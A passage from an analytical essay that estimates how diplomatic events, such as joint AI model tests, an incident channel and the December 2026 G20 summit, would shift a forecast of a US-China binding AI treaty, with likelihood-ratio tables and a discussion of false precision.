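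Cancellation over chips would be worse. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of its September proposal for the system. If Beijing ended the talks over those controls, it would suggest that China would not discuss safety separately from access to hardware. A ratio of 0.6 would then be reasonable and would reduce the forecast to 2.4%. Such a break need not be permanent, since the partial test ban came only nine months after the Cuban missile crisis.

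**China withdraws its nominee from the Report's panel.** A ratio of 0.8 is more realistic here and lowers the forecast to 3.2%. The earlier example used 0.2, which the American departure suggests is too low. If Yi Zeng retired and Beijing nominated someone else, the forecast should not change.

The absence of a joint test would also change the forecast. In the example for degree 5, no joint test takes place by the end of 2028 in 55% of futures with an agreement and 82% of those without one. The ratio is 0.67, which lowers a 4% forecast to 2.7%. Time passing without an agreement lowers the forecast separately. If the chance of an agreement were spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030, about half of it would be gone by the end of 2028.

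### Are these numbers false precision?

A ratio of 1.4 is a guess about futures that nobody can observe, though it looks like a measurement. The historical record is too small and selective for anyone to make a better guess from it. An official who sees "4%" in a briefing may also forget where it came from and treat it as a finding.

Conditional forecasts are particularly hard to check because only one of the alternative conditions can occur. Metaculus hosted a pair of forecasts on a US-China AI treaty. Its users gave the treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. Metaculus judged that the first condition had been met, no treaty followed, and the site annulled the second forecast. No one can tell whether the TikTok decision made a treaty less likely or the 11 people who answered were wrong about its effect.

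Better forecasters may not soon settle how much each kind of engagement should change a forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

A forecaster who avoids numbers still has to decide how much a piece of news matters. If two analysts call a joint test "encouraging" but one means 5% and the other means 30%, they disagree without noticing. Using numbers also makes it easier to notice errors, such as counting one decision four times or forgetting that the United States must also agree.

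A useful check is to change the inputs and see which conclusions survive.

| Starting forecast | After a ratio of 1.1 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 5.8% | 11% |
| 4% | 4.4% | 11% | 20% |
| 8% | 8.7% | 21% | 34% |

The starting forecast affects the final forecast far more than another seat on a panel does. Two people who start at 2% and 8% will still disagree after the best possible news at degrees 1 to 3, so they should debate their starting points. Access to unreleased models would change the forecast a great deal from any starting point in the table.

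The objection is therefore right about the decimals, since a move from 4% to 4.4% is too small to report. A forecaster should say "about 4%" both before and after. The objection is much less persuasive against the order of the degrees, which would stay the same even with large errors in the individual ratios. The ratios for degrees 6 and 7 are the least certain, because no rivals have yet done either of those things with AI.

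Forecasters can at least test their judgement on the intermediate steps towards a treaty. One Manifold question is whether the US and China will issue an official statement on joint AI benchmarks by the end of 2027. To count, the document must be jointly published and supported at the level of a cabinet member or deputy. People who predict such steps well deserve somewhat more trust on the treaty itself, though a good record on meetings and documents may not carry over to predicting binding limits.

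### What to watch

The next event is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend (Interfax, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026). A Trump–Xi meeting there should not by itself change a forecast, since it would be their fourth of the year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. One of the three priorities listed in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) is "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone", which suggests a focus on adoption rather than limits.

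Any useful news from Miami would probably come from a statement by the two governments rather than from the G20 as a whole. If both published the same rules for the incident channel, with named offices and a definition of a serious incident, a ratio of 1.2 would be fair. An order to begin negotiating binding limits would justify a ratio of about 5, though the biological weapons talks show that negotiators can have a mandate and a full draft and still fail.

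The later dates below are partly estimates based on the timing of past editions of the Report and past Shanghai conferences. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the dialogue's next exchange was due by November, so the date of end of March 2027 allows four months for delay.

| Date | Outcome | Ratio | A 4% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
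| 14–15 December 2026, G20 in Miami | The leaders repeat their September promises | 1.0 | 4.0% |
| | Both governments publish rules for the incident channel | 1.2 | 4.8% |
| | Both promise joint tests | 1.5 | 5.9% |
| | Both order negotiations on binding limits | 5 | 17% |
| Early 2027, third edition of the Report | China keeps its nominee | 1.0 | 4.0% |
| | China leaves the panel | 0.8 | 3.2% |
| 31 March 2027, cut-off for the delayed round | Evaluators from both countries have exchanged test methods | 1.5 | 5.9% |
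| | The two sides have still not met | 0.85 | 3.4% |
| July 2027, Shanghai conference | CnAISDA holds another meeting on evaluation | 1.0 | 4.0% |
| | CAICT and CAISI publish a joint test | 2.5 | 9.4% |
| 31 December 2027, deadline for the Manifold question | The governments have issued a joint benchmark statement | 1.8 | 7.0% |
| | They have not | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| July 2029, six months into the next US presidency | The dialogue continues | 1.3 | 5.1% |
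| | It has lapsed, as the Geneva channel did | 0.7 | 2.8% |

Each row starts from 4% with no other news, so the ratios in the column shouldn't be multiplied together. For example, a promise of joint tests in Miami and a published test in Shanghai would be two stages of the same project, so the second ratio should replace the first.

The largest update at degree 6 would be justified if American government evaluators saw a leading Chinese developer's model before the public did, with Beijing's approval. This event has no set date, but forecasters can check for it whenever such a developer announces a model.
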